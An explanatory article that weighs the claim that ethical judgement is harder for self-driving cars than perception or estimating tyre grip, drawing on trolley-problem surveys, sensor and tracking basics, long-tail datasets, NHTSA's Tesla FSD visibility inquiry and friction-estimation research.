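# Is ethical judgement the hardest problem for self-driving cars?

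## What does the claim say, and what does a self-driving car have to do?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a journey without a person supervising it. Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the street. Computers use those measurements to work out what is there and choose a path, and motors and brakes make the car follow it.

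Writers on self-driving cars often say that moral judgement is the hardest thing to build into them, harder than recognising what is on the road or "traction mapping" (knowing how much grip the tyres have). These three terms are not equally clear.

A self-driving car's clearest task is recognising what is on the road. Engineers call this perception, and it is done by software that turns sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds.

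Traction mapping is not a standard engineering term. The closest match is a US patent, *Vehicle traction map for autonomous vehicles*, in which a computer derives a "traction value" from the car's sensors, assigns it to a location on the road, and extrapolates it to other locations by comparing their surface characteristics. A related application, *System and Method to Determine Traction of Discrete Locations* (2017), claims priority from a December 2015 filing, so the idea is about as old as the ethical debate. University engineers tend to speak of friction instead. Gao, Beal and colleagues (2022) write in *Boxes-based Representation and Data Sharing of Road Surface Friction* that maps of the friction between tyres and road are among the most important data for vehicle stability and safety. Friction here means the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest force the tyres can pass to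 the road divided by the load on them. It is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. Traction mapping is best understood as two tasks, estimating grip under the car and mapping it along the road ahead.

That leaves ethical judgement, which people use in two quite different senses.

### Choosing victims and dividing risk

In the narrow sense, ethical judgement means choosing whom to harm in a dilemma case, a situation in which every available manoeuvre would seriously harm someone and the car's choice determines who is harmed. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) presented three such cases to the people they surveyed. In the first, the car must kill either several pedestrians or one passer-by. In the second, it must kill either one pedestrian or its own passenger, and in the third, either several pedestrians or its own passenger. All three are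 based on the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

Bonnefon and colleagues admitted that their scenarios left out uncertainty about what would happen, and they offered a more difficult case. They asked whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle because the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Nobody is certain to die in this case, so the question is about risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person.

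In the broad sense, ethical judgement means dividing risk among people in all driving. It includes deciding how fast to pass a school gate, and how much room to leave a cyclist when leaving more means moving closer to oncoming traffic. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* calls this "mundane ethics". Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that attention to the trolley problem had led experts to overlook design choices that matter far more morally.

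The claim can be read narrowly, as being about an event that most self-driving cars will never encounter, or broadly, as being about every minute on the road, even when nothing happens. A reader can accept it in one sense and reject it in the other.

### Where the claim came from

The claim took shape between about 2013 and 2018, mostly in philosophy and psychology. Its best-known source is the last paragraph of the paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, who call figuring out how to build ethical autonomous machines "one of the thorniest challenges in artificial intelligence today". The version published in *Science*, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016), calls defining the cars' moral algorithms "a formidable challenge" in its abstract.

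Both phrases are weaker than the claim. "One of" allows for other thorny challenges, and the sentence is about machines in general. It cites a news feature on many kinds of robots, including a toy that reminds people to take their medicine. The 2015 paper also doesn't compare ethics with perception or grip.

The popular versions are also more careful than one might expect. Science News' *Five challenges for self-driving cars* listed ethical dilemmas alongside sensing, unexpected encounters, the handover between person and car, and hacking, without ranking them. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare. Its press release, as posted on Scimex, said that driverless vehicles would have to navigate "not only the road, but also the moral dilemmas" of unavoidable accidents, but did not say which was harder. PBS's *Can Autonomous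 Cars Learn to be Moral?* opened with a driver forced to choose between hitting two hikers and going over a cliff, then conceded that such situations are unlikely. By contrast, the real death in the same article, in May 2016, happened because Tesla's Autopilot failed to spot a white trailer against a bright sky.

So readers seem to have turned more cautious statements into the claim that ethics is harder than everything else. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) similarly say in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* that the scientific debate and media coverage lead potential users to assume, incorrectly, that simplified dilemmas are the most prominent problem left to solve. The concern behind the claim persists in the academic literature. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom) starts from the premise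 that work on the ethical decision-making of future cars should not be put off.

Hardly any cars drove without a human aboard at the time. Science News noted that Uber's cabs in Pittsburgh and Google's prototypes all had human supervisors. Even in mid-2020, 66 companies held permits to test in California with a safety driver, and only two of them could test without one, according to *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator for vehicle safety. People therefore had to imagine how driverless cars would go wrong, and an ethical dilemma is much easier to imagine than a car failing to detect a trailer.

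### Four meanings of "hardest"

"Hardest" needs to be defined as carefully as "ethical". A task could be the hardest in at least four senses, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

- It could be the task that most often causes failures. Crash reports and recalls bear on this.
- It could be the task that most limits where the cars may drive. The evidence is in the roads and weather that companies leave out.
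- It could be the task with the least exact specification, where a specification is a statement of what the software must do, exact enough that a test can show whether it did.
- It could be the task on which people agree least, which is a matter for surveys, laws and moral argument.

A problem can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company keeps its cars in the garage whenever it snows. Snow then causes none of its crashes, but may keep its cars out of whole cities for months. People might never agree on whether a car should sacrifice its passenger, even if no car ever faces that choice. And engineers can specify a task well but still fail at it. "Report every pedestrian within 50 metres" is fairly easy to test but very hard to do every time.

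The claim that ethics is the hardest problem may well be true if "hardest" means hardest to agree on, but false if it means most likely to cause crashes. Following the software through an ordinary driving situation helps show which tasks could fail, and how.

### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

NHTSA divides the work of an automated driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control. Engineers commonly separate prediction from planning, using prediction software to estimate where other road users will go in the next few seconds.

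For example, a car is driving at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, along a street where a delivery van is stopped at the kerb. The other figures are invented, but they show the kind of information that passes from stage to stage.

Perception receives camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements many times a second. At first, the list it passes on contains a stationary van and, in a careful design, a note that the strip of road beyond the van is out of sight. Then a shoulder and a leg appear past the van's far end. The software can't work out the person's speed from a single image, so it needs several in a row, and meanwhile the car travels more than a metre every tenth of a second. The new entry on the list might read "pedestrian, 80 per cent likely; 20 metres ahead; two metres to the right of the car's path; moving left at 1.5 metres a second".

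Prediction uses this list and a map of the lanes and crossings to produce several possible futures, with a probability for each. For example, there might be a 60 per cent chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and enters the car's path in a little over a second, a 30 per cent chance that she sees the car and stops beside the van, and a 10 per cent chance that she turns back. No sensor measures what she intends, which human drivers infer from posture and glances. Missy Cummings, who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, told Science News that it is challenging for a computer to work out whether a child is about to dart into the road.

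The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It receives the objects around the car and their possible movements, then generates candidate paths, such as braking hard in the lane, braking gently, swerving left or carrying on. A cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things like collision risk, harsh braking and delay, gives each candidate a score, and the planner picks the one with the lowest. Engineers can also impose hard constraints, which are rules the planner may never break whatever the score, such as a ban on swerving into an occupied lane. The planner then outputs a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.

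A self-driving car has to plan for some of the unlikely things other road users might do, but not all of them. NHTSA describes a research measure, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, that assumes the best response from the car and the worst choices from everyone else. A car that drove on that assumption past every parked van would hardly move. But it can't plan only for the most likely future either, because it would eventually hit someone.

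Control turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. It continually compares the car's position with that path and corrects any difference. Grip limits what it can do, because the brakes can apply more force than the tyres can transfer to the road. A car travelling at 40 km/h can easily stop within twenty metres on dry asphalt, but it needs far more room on ice. If the planner has assumed the wrong surface, control cannot make up for the error.

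The car then repeats the whole sequence before it has carried out more than a small part of the last plan. If the pedestrian stops, the next plan includes less braking.

Roff's objection to the trolley problem rests on this repetition. She expected self-driving cars to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process. Software of this kind works from a "belief", a set of probabilities over the states the world might be in, because it never has access to the true state. A "policy" pairs each belief with an action, and the aim is to find the policy that yields the most reward over a long run of actions, with later rewards counting for less. She granted that the full calculation is often intractable and that engineers resort to approximations. Companies may use other mathematics, but her description fits the case of the van. The software never makes a single choice between two certain outcomes.

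Long before the pedestrian appeared, somebody had decided that 40 km/h was an acceptable speed past a blind gap. That decision weighed a few seconds of the passengers' time against danger to anyone who might step out. It was an ethical judgement in the broad sense, even though the car never had to choose whom to harm.

### Who is driving, and where

Systems differ in how much of this the software does alone. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sets out the usual scale in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, describes the levels in plain terms.

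Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must remain fully and continuously engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also does all the driving in some circumstances, but nobody has to be ready to take over, so anyone inside is a passenger. A Level 5 system can do all the driving in all circumstances.

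The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one car can offer several levels. SAE International also defines the levels by the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

With driver assistance, a person is supposed to make the judgement calls, and a failure may be the person's, the system's or both. Only a driverless car's software has to handle everything that happens within its limits.

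Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developers designed the system. One system might cover only dry city streets in daylight. The domain is partly a safety measure and partly a way to postpone unsolved problems. The MIT roboticist John Leonard told Science News that he had seen promising results for rain but that "snow is a hard one". A company can exclude snow from the domain. Ethical judgement in the broad sense seems harder to exclude, because driving on any street with people on it involves some division of risk.

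### One network or several stages

The van example assumed a modular system, in which separate pieces of software pass results to one another. Perception in such a system usually relies on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. People can still inspect what passes between the stages. If the car hits the pedestrian, investigators can check whether she was on the list of objects that perception produced. If she was missing, perception failed, but if she was listed with the right speed and the car still carried on, the fault lies in a later stage.

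An end-to-end driver is a single trained neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path without separate hand-written stages. Its designers don't have to decide in advance what belongs on the list of objects, so the network can use cues that nobody thought to name. However, there may be no list to inspect after a crash. Some designs fall between the two, such as a single network that also produces an object list for engineers to check.

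The claim that ethics is harder than perception fits a modular car best, because there the two are at least partly separate tasks. In an end-to-end driver, the same trained network handles both, and they are hard to separate. Ethical priorities still enter through the examples and rewards that engineers choose for training.

The Conversation argues that engineers can't avoid the ethical choices by making cars copy human drivers. The engineers would still be making wide-ranging decisions about safety and mobility, and people are a poor model. The article cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network trained on such driving could learn to do the same without any engineer programming it to.

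## How hard is it for the car to recognise what is around it?

Modular and end-to-end driving systems start from the same raw measurements. Each kind of sensor misses something, and much of perception is making up for these gaps.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, which is enough to read a sign or tell a police uniform from a raincoat. The camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it from the size of familiar things or from how the image changes as the car moves. A camera also needs light and contrast to separate an object from its background, as Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* explains.

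Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away comes back after about 133 billionths of a second, and that delay gives the distance directly. Many thousands of pulses in different directions produce a three-dimensional outline of the street, day or night. The outline has no colour, so lidar can't show which lamp of a traffic light is on.

Radar does much the same with radio waves, which keep working in fog, glare and dust. It can also measure speed, because waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency. But its picture is coarse, and it measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object. The pedestrian who steps out from behind the van is walking almost straight across that line, so radar picks up little of her movement.

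Engineers combine these measurements in a process called fusion. In late fusion, the software detects objects in each sensor's data separately, then matches the resulting lists. In early fusion, it merges the measurements before looking for objects. Early fusion can use evidence too weak to count alone, such as a faint smudge in the image at the same spot as three laser echoes. Late fusion is easier to inspect after a crash. Both need exact timing. If the timing between two sensors is off by a twentieth of a second, a car travelling at 40 km/h will record a parked van in two positions more than half a metre apart.

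Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. But a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both, and then the second sensor adds nothing. The real benefit lies somewhere between these extremes.

### From measurements to a tracked pedestrian

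Perception software has three jobs to do with this data. The first is detection, which means finding that something is there. A neural network processes the measurements and outputs boxes in space, each with a score for how strongly the data inside resemble an object. The second is classification, which means assigning the object a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. One network, trained on examples that people labelled by hand, often does both. They are still separate jobs, because a car can detect an obstacle without identifying it, and its planner can brake for an unknown object.

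The third job is tracking, which links the boxes in one frame to the boxes in the next. The tracker predicts where each object on its list will be a moment later and looks for a new box nearby. If it finds one, it shifts its estimate of the object's position and speed part of the way towards the new measurement. A box that matches nothing starts a new track, and the tracker drops any track that goes without a match for several frames.

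Tracking the pedestrian takes time because the car needs several frames of sensor data to estimate her speed accurately. In an invented but realistic example, she walks at 1.5 metres a second and the sensors deliver ten frames a second, so she moves 15 centimetres between frames. If each measurement of her position is typically wrong by 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two frames is typically wrong by 1.4 metres a second, which is nearly her actual speed. Fitting a line through five frames cuts the error to about 0.3 metres a second, and using ten frames cuts it to about 0.1. But the car travels more than four metres while it collects five frames and ten metres while it collects ten, and she was only 20 metres away at the start.

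A wrong or unstable classification makes this worse, because the software uses an object's type to estimate how it will move. Chen, Chu and colleagues recount in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her about six seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection happens when the perception software leaves a real object off its list. A false alarm happens when it lists a hazard that doesn't exist, such as a shadow listed as a pedestrian. Both depend on a threshold, the lowest score at which the software treats a box as a real object.

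Imagine a test with 1,000 pedestrians and 100,000 harmless shadows, posters and bin bags. Most pedestrians get high scores and most shadows get low ones, but some of each fall in the middle. The results might look like this:

| Lowest score that counts as a pedestrian | Pedestrians missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5,000 |

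Everything that passes a confidence threshold of 0.9 also passes one of 0.5, along with some extra pedestrians and shadows. Lowering the threshold can therefore never increase the misses or reduce the false alarms, provided the network and the data stay the same.

False alarms are dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may get hit from behind. Engineers have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid hitting one pedestrian, so choosing a threshold for braking is partly a value judgement. They can reduce both false alarms and missed detections only by improving the scores, with better sensors, better training or more frames, and waiting for more frames means the car travels further before it reacts.

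The planner can make the choice less stark by responding in proportion to the evidence. Chen and colleagues describe a car nearing a crossing at night. Because the light is poor and the shape ahead is partly hidden, the software cannot tell whether it is a pedestrian or a stationary object. Waiting for certainty leads to a near-collision. If the car instead eases off at a pedestrian score of 0.2 and brakes hard only at 0.9, a false alarm delays it by a second or two, and it responds earlier to a real pedestrian.

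### Seeing cones and knowing that the lane is closed

All of this produces a list of objects, but a driver also has to know what the objects mean together. The car might correctly locate eight traffic cones. If they run diagonally across the lane, the lane is closed, even though the car's stored map may still show it as open. If they are stacked on the back of a lorry, they aren't marking anything, and a single cone in the gutter has probably blown there.

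Gestures are harder still. Science News gave the example of a traffic officer waving vehicles through a red light, which self-driving cars struggle to interpret. Software that correctly detects the officer as a pedestrian standing in a junction would still have to work out that the arm movement is a signal, which lane it is for, and that it overrides the light. Cummings argued in the same article that simple rules won't always work here, because nobody can write code for every scenario in advance.

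This part of perception is also hard to specify. Engineers can easily test whether the software reported every cone, but to test whether it correctly reported a lane as open or closed, people must first agree on the right answer, and they may disagree when the roadworks are half dismantled. So ethical judgement isn't the only task for which engineers lack an exact specification.

After a crash, it can be difficult to tell whether the car failed to recognise something or recognised it and responded wrongly. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, that police had marked with cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active,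 according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If it was, the car's logs might show whether the software missed the cones or detected them and kept driving.

### How well do models handle rare scenes?

Researchers now build datasets specifically from unusual scenes, which they call the long tail of driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe one from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. To measure how rare such scenes are, they searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted 30 per cent of those, leaving about 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

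The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. They include road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, cyclists losing control, and animals or furniture on the road. One scene shows a flock of birds, which is hard to represent as a box with a position and a speed.

Each model in the test receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It must produce a path for the next five seconds. Trained raters have already scored three possible paths for the scene. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for every failure to drive safely, obey the law or react in time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the model's path is close to a rated path, it gets that path's score. At normal speeds, it must be within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Outside those limits the score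 falls steeply, but never below 4.

The six research models that Xu and colleagues compare in detail had average scores between 7.543 and 7.986, above the raters' minimum of 6 for a safe and feasible path. Those averages could still include poor results in many scenes. A model that scored 10 in two scenes out of three and the lowest possible score of 4 in the third would average 8, slightly more than the best of the six. The test also measures perception only indirectly, because it scores the path a model chooses and not the objects it recognises. It provides no lidar or radar data, and it runs on recordings, so a model's mistake never changes what happens next. The models were also not Waymo's own commercial driver.

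A newer dataset, *nuReasoning* (2026), contains 20,000 clips that people have checked. An automatic system first rated each candidate clip for difficulty, and only those scoring 5 or more went to human experts. The experts confirmed 81.72 per cent of these as rare events that mattered for driving, so they disagreed with the automatic rating almost one time in five.

About 81 per cent of the clips in the final collection score 5 or 6, which means the car has to do something like yield, slow down or leave more room. Another 18 per cent score 7 or 8, for situations such as strong braking or a hidden hazard. The hardest scenes, which score 9 or 10, make up only 0.4 per cent, or about 80 of the 20,000 clips, even though the collection contains only unusual scenes.

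### Why more driving helps slowly

Suppose a fleet drives 220 million miles. A scene that occurs once every hundred miles turns up about 2.2 million times, and one that occurs once every million miles turns up about 220 times. A scene that occurs once every hundred million miles turns up about twice on average, and there is roughly a one-in-nine chance that the fleet never meets it.

Two hundred and twenty examples may be too few, because they won't all be alike. If they divide evenly among ten combinations of light, weather and road layout, there are 22 of each, and engineers have to keep some back for testing. Even if the cars handled all 220 without a mistake, we could be 95 per cent confident only that they fail in fewer than about 1.4 per cent of such scenes.

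More data helps with common scenes first. A million miles of driving gives a network about 10,000 examples of a scene that occurs once every hundred miles, but perhaps only one example of a rare scene. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so the common scene influences the network far more. By the time the fleet has collected a few hundred examples of the rare scene, further examples of the common one barely improve the network.

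A car can also encounter rare scenes often, because there are many kinds of them. If there are a thousand kinds and each occurs once in a million miles, a car encounters one every thousand miles on average. A robotaxi can cover that distance in a few days.

Engineers try to make faster progress by searching their logs for rare scenes, simulating new ones and giving them extra weight in training. The gains can be modest. When Xu and colleagues trained a baseline model on their rare scenes, its score on a similar internal test rose from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more cameras raised it to 7.30. These results come from one model and about 2,000 training segments, so a much larger collection might help more.

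### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidar sensors and six radar sensors, according to Digital Trends. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and it has never shipped a car with lidar.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given two main reasons for relying on cameras, both quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The first is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. The second is that Tesla's cameras became so good that adding radar made the combined signal noisier.

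Conflicting sensor readings are a real difficulty. A metal bridge or a drain cover can return a radar echo much like that of a stopped car. If the cameras show a clear road, the software has to rely on one sensor or the other. Relying on the radar produces false alarms, but ignoring it loses much of the benefit of having it. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car, which gives Tesla a lot of driving data to learn from.

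The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It shows that something with a human brain can drive by sight, but not that today's networks can, and people crash in glare too. Jalopnik asks why a company would give up equipment that can detect things people can't. It adds that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. That is roughly true of radar but less so of lidar, because thick fog scatters laser light as well.

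Crash records haven't settled the dispute. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that there isn't enough data to call one type of technology safer than the rest. The companies differ in their software, streets and operating hours as well as their sensors. Waymo's cars have lidar, but one still killed a cat called KitKat late one night in 2025, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a Chinese news report.

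### The US inquiry into Tesla's cameras

The most detailed public evidence on cameras in poor visibility comes from an NHTSA inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD requires a driver who pays attention at all times. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, as Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) explains. By then the inquiry covered nine incidents, one of them fatal, and NHTSA was looking at six more crashes.

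NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect that conditions such as glare or airborne dust were impairing its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency also learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

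NHTSA is concerned that the software fails to detect when glare has degraded the cameras' view, as it does with any camera, and to warn the driver in time. Such a warning system also produces false alarms, and drivers soon learn to ignore an alert that sounds whenever the sun is low.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. Tesla said that limits in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine incidents therefore don't provide a reliable failure rate.

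NHTSA followed up in July with a long list of questions for Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away Tesla's cars can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

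Other questions concern "direct photon counting", which Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare. The term appears to mean giving the network the camera chip's raw light readings before the usual processing turns them into a picture. In March, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for at least one of them to 23 September. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to mid-October lists the engineering analysis as the latest step in the visibility inquiry and lists no recall.

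### Grey kittens in Austin

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its headlights or wipers, so darkness is mostly a separate problem. But darkness has limited Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers without the attentive driver that FSD requires. On 3 October 2026 Musk announced that the service in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m., as Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Asked why it couldn't run later, Musk said the company was mainly working on keeping the cars from hitting pets that are hard to see after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac", a phrase the Los Angeles Times also quotes.

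A kitten is hard to detect partly because it covers so few pixels. If a camera spreads 2,400 pixels across a 120-degree view, an adult pedestrian 40 metres away is nearly 50 pixels tall, while an animal 25 centimetres high is about seven. If the animal is almost the same grey as the road, the network has very little information for detecting it. Lidar doesn't depend on the difference in colour, but only a few of its pulses would hit so small an animal at that distance. Musk's answer, IT之家 reports, is that photon counting lets ordinary cameras work well in the dark.

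He gave no detection figures, so his statement doesn't establish that pets are the only obstacle. But he is the company's chief executive, and he named perception as the main reason for keeping its driverless cars off the road at certain hours. Digital Trends notes that the service opened in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, so even the extended schedule ends earlier than the original one. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars operate around the clock.

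### What is solved and what is not

Detecting vehicles and pedestrians in plain view on a dry street is close to solved for cars with several kinds of sensor. The evidence is indirect, because crash statistics measure the whole driving system, not just detection. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 11 with serious injuries. These are the company's own figures, and the Los Angeles Times notes that experts caution about the mild weather and controlled conditions. But a car that often missed pedestrians would be very unlikely to have such a record.

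Detecting small animals in the dark remains an open problem, as does getting the software to detect when a camera has lost detail. Engineers at least know how to measure both problems, and extra sensors would probably help. Extra sensors would help much less when a car meets half-dismantled roadworks or an officer's wave, because it may already have detected every object correctly.

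## How hard is it to know how much grip the road gives?

A car that has recognised everything on the street still needs to know how hard it can brake and turn. Both limits depend on the friction coefficient, μ, which is the ratio of the largest force the tyres can exert along the road to the load on them. A 1,600 kg car presses down on the road with a force of about 15,700 newtons. On dry asphalt, where μ is about 0.8, its tyres can brake with a force of about 12,600 newtons. On ice, where μ may be 0.1, the limit is less than 1,600 newtons, however good the brakes are.

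### Braking distance and the limit on swerving

The braking distance follows from the energy the tyres have to remove. A car of mass m travelling at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². On a level road the braking force can be at most μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Over a distance d, that force removes an energy of μmgd. Setting the two energies equal gives:

d = v²/(2μg)

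The mass cancels out, so a full car needs no more room than an empty one if its tyres grip equally well. Halving μ doubles the distance, and doubling the speed quadruples it. The formula leaves out the distance the car covers before the brakes act. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, it gives these results:

| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Speed left at the point where the car on dry asphalt has stopped | Speed from which the car could stop by that point |
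|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 12 m | 0 | 50 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.3 | 33 m | 40 km/h | 31 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 47 km/h | 18 km/h |

The pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van was 20 metres from a car doing 40 km/h. That car needs 8 metres to stop on dry asphalt, 21 on packed snow and 63 on ice.

Swerving doesn't get round the problem, because braking and steering draw on the same grip. If a_x is the car's deceleration and a_y its sideways acceleration, then:

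a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

This is an approximation, since tyres grip slightly differently lengthwise and sideways. At μ = 0.3, μg is 2.94 m/s² and its square is about 8.7. A swerve of 2 m/s² uses up 4 of that and leaves 4.7. The square root of 4.7 is about 2.2, so the car can still brake at about 2.2 m/s², roughly a quarter less than it could without swerving. On dry asphalt the same swerve reduces braking by about 3 per cent, and on ice the car can't swerve that hard at all.

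### Friction used and friction available

In 2016 the blog post *Yikes*, which attacked the fuss over trolley problems, assumed that self-driving cars would be "constantly measuring traction and road conditions". A car can easily measure how much friction it is using, because it measures its own acceleration, but the friction available is harder to measure. If a car pulls away gently and uses a friction coefficient of 0.15, this shows only that the road offers at least 0.15, which is true of both dry asphalt and packed snow.

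The oldest method of estimating grip uses wheel slip. A tyre is elastic, so a wheel that drives a car forward turns slightly faster than it would if it were just rolling. Slip is that difference in speed divided by the speed of the car. It grows in proportion to the driving force at first, then rises sharply near the limit of grip. The peak force gives the friction coefficient, μ.

Gustafsson (1996), in *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*, tried to predict the peak from the first, gentle part of the curve. He noted that ordinary driving uses a friction of less than 0.2. Classical tyre theory implied that the early slope should be the same on every surface, but an earlier study had found small differences. Gustafsson confirmed these differences on ice and snow, using a Volvo driven more than 15,000 km.

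The differences in slip are tiny. Suppose the slope is 35 on asphalt and 25 on ice, in line with his results for one winter tyre. When the car uses a friction of 0.1, slip is 2.9 parts per thousand on asphalt and 4.0 on ice. At 50 km/h, the wheel speeds differ by less than two centimetres a second.

Gustafsson concluded that the method could still distinguish two friction classes, probably three. His prototype raised the alarm and estimated the friction correctly on a highway covered in invisible ice. But the slope also depended on the tyre. Letting half a bar of air out of a driven tyre lowered the slope by 20 per cent, enough to make good asphalt look slippery. He designed the classifier to switch off when it detected abnormal tyre pressure, during the first 10 km of a drive, in sharp bends and during braking.

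The classes are also coarse. His lowest class covers all friction coefficients below 0.3, and within it the braking distance from 50 km/h can be 33 metres or 98 metres.

Steering provides similar information. Hahn, Rajamani and Alexander (2002) estimated the friction coefficient, μ, from the car's sideways motion. They used a model of how the sideways force on a tyre depends on μ and on the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. This method gets almost no information on a straight road.

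### Why the car has to push the tyres to their limit

Gustafsson suspected that very accurate estimates would need hard braking or spinning wheels, and thirty years later this is still the central difficulty. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) therefore uses only the moments when a car reaches the limit of its grip. Its method, FrictionMap, analyses recordings after the drive. It first reconstructs the car's motion and the forces on its tyres, then discards every moment when slip was below 15 per cent, which is dozens of times the slip of normal driving. For each remaining moment, it divides the total horizontal force on the tyre by the load. It keeps the five highest values from each 20-metre stretch of road, and a statistical model fills in the gaps between them.

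FrictionMap's estimates were wrong by 0.05 on average. Eight versions of the usual approach, which estimates friction during the drive, had average errors between 0.10 and 0.29. The tests took place in a simulation on perfectly flat ground, with a route full of sharp acceleration, braking and steering. Ojala chose that route to make the limit visible, and he expects worse results from natural driving.

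An error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient, μ, can matter a great deal on ice. If μ is 0.10 and the car estimates it at 0.15, the car calculates that it can stop from 50 km/h in 66 metres, but it needs 98. On dry asphalt, the same error changes the stopping distance by less than a metre.

A robotaxi can't keep skidding to find out how slippery the road is, so some engineers try to identify the surface from data collected during gentle driving. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, trained two models on signals such as wheel speeds and acceleration from an electric car on winter tyres. The data covered about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp surfaces and 10 hours on snow or ice, mostly on public roads. One model recognised 92 per cent of the snow and ice samples and the other 89 per cent, and both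 correctly classified at least 98 per cent of the dry and damp samples.

These figures probably overstate how well the models perform. The better model used four-second samples of driving, with a new sample starting every tenth of a second. The researchers divided the samples at random between training and testing, so a test sample could share 3.9 of its four seconds with a training sample. They acknowledge this problem. They also left out wet roads and slush, and only separated surfaces into two groups, without estimating μ.

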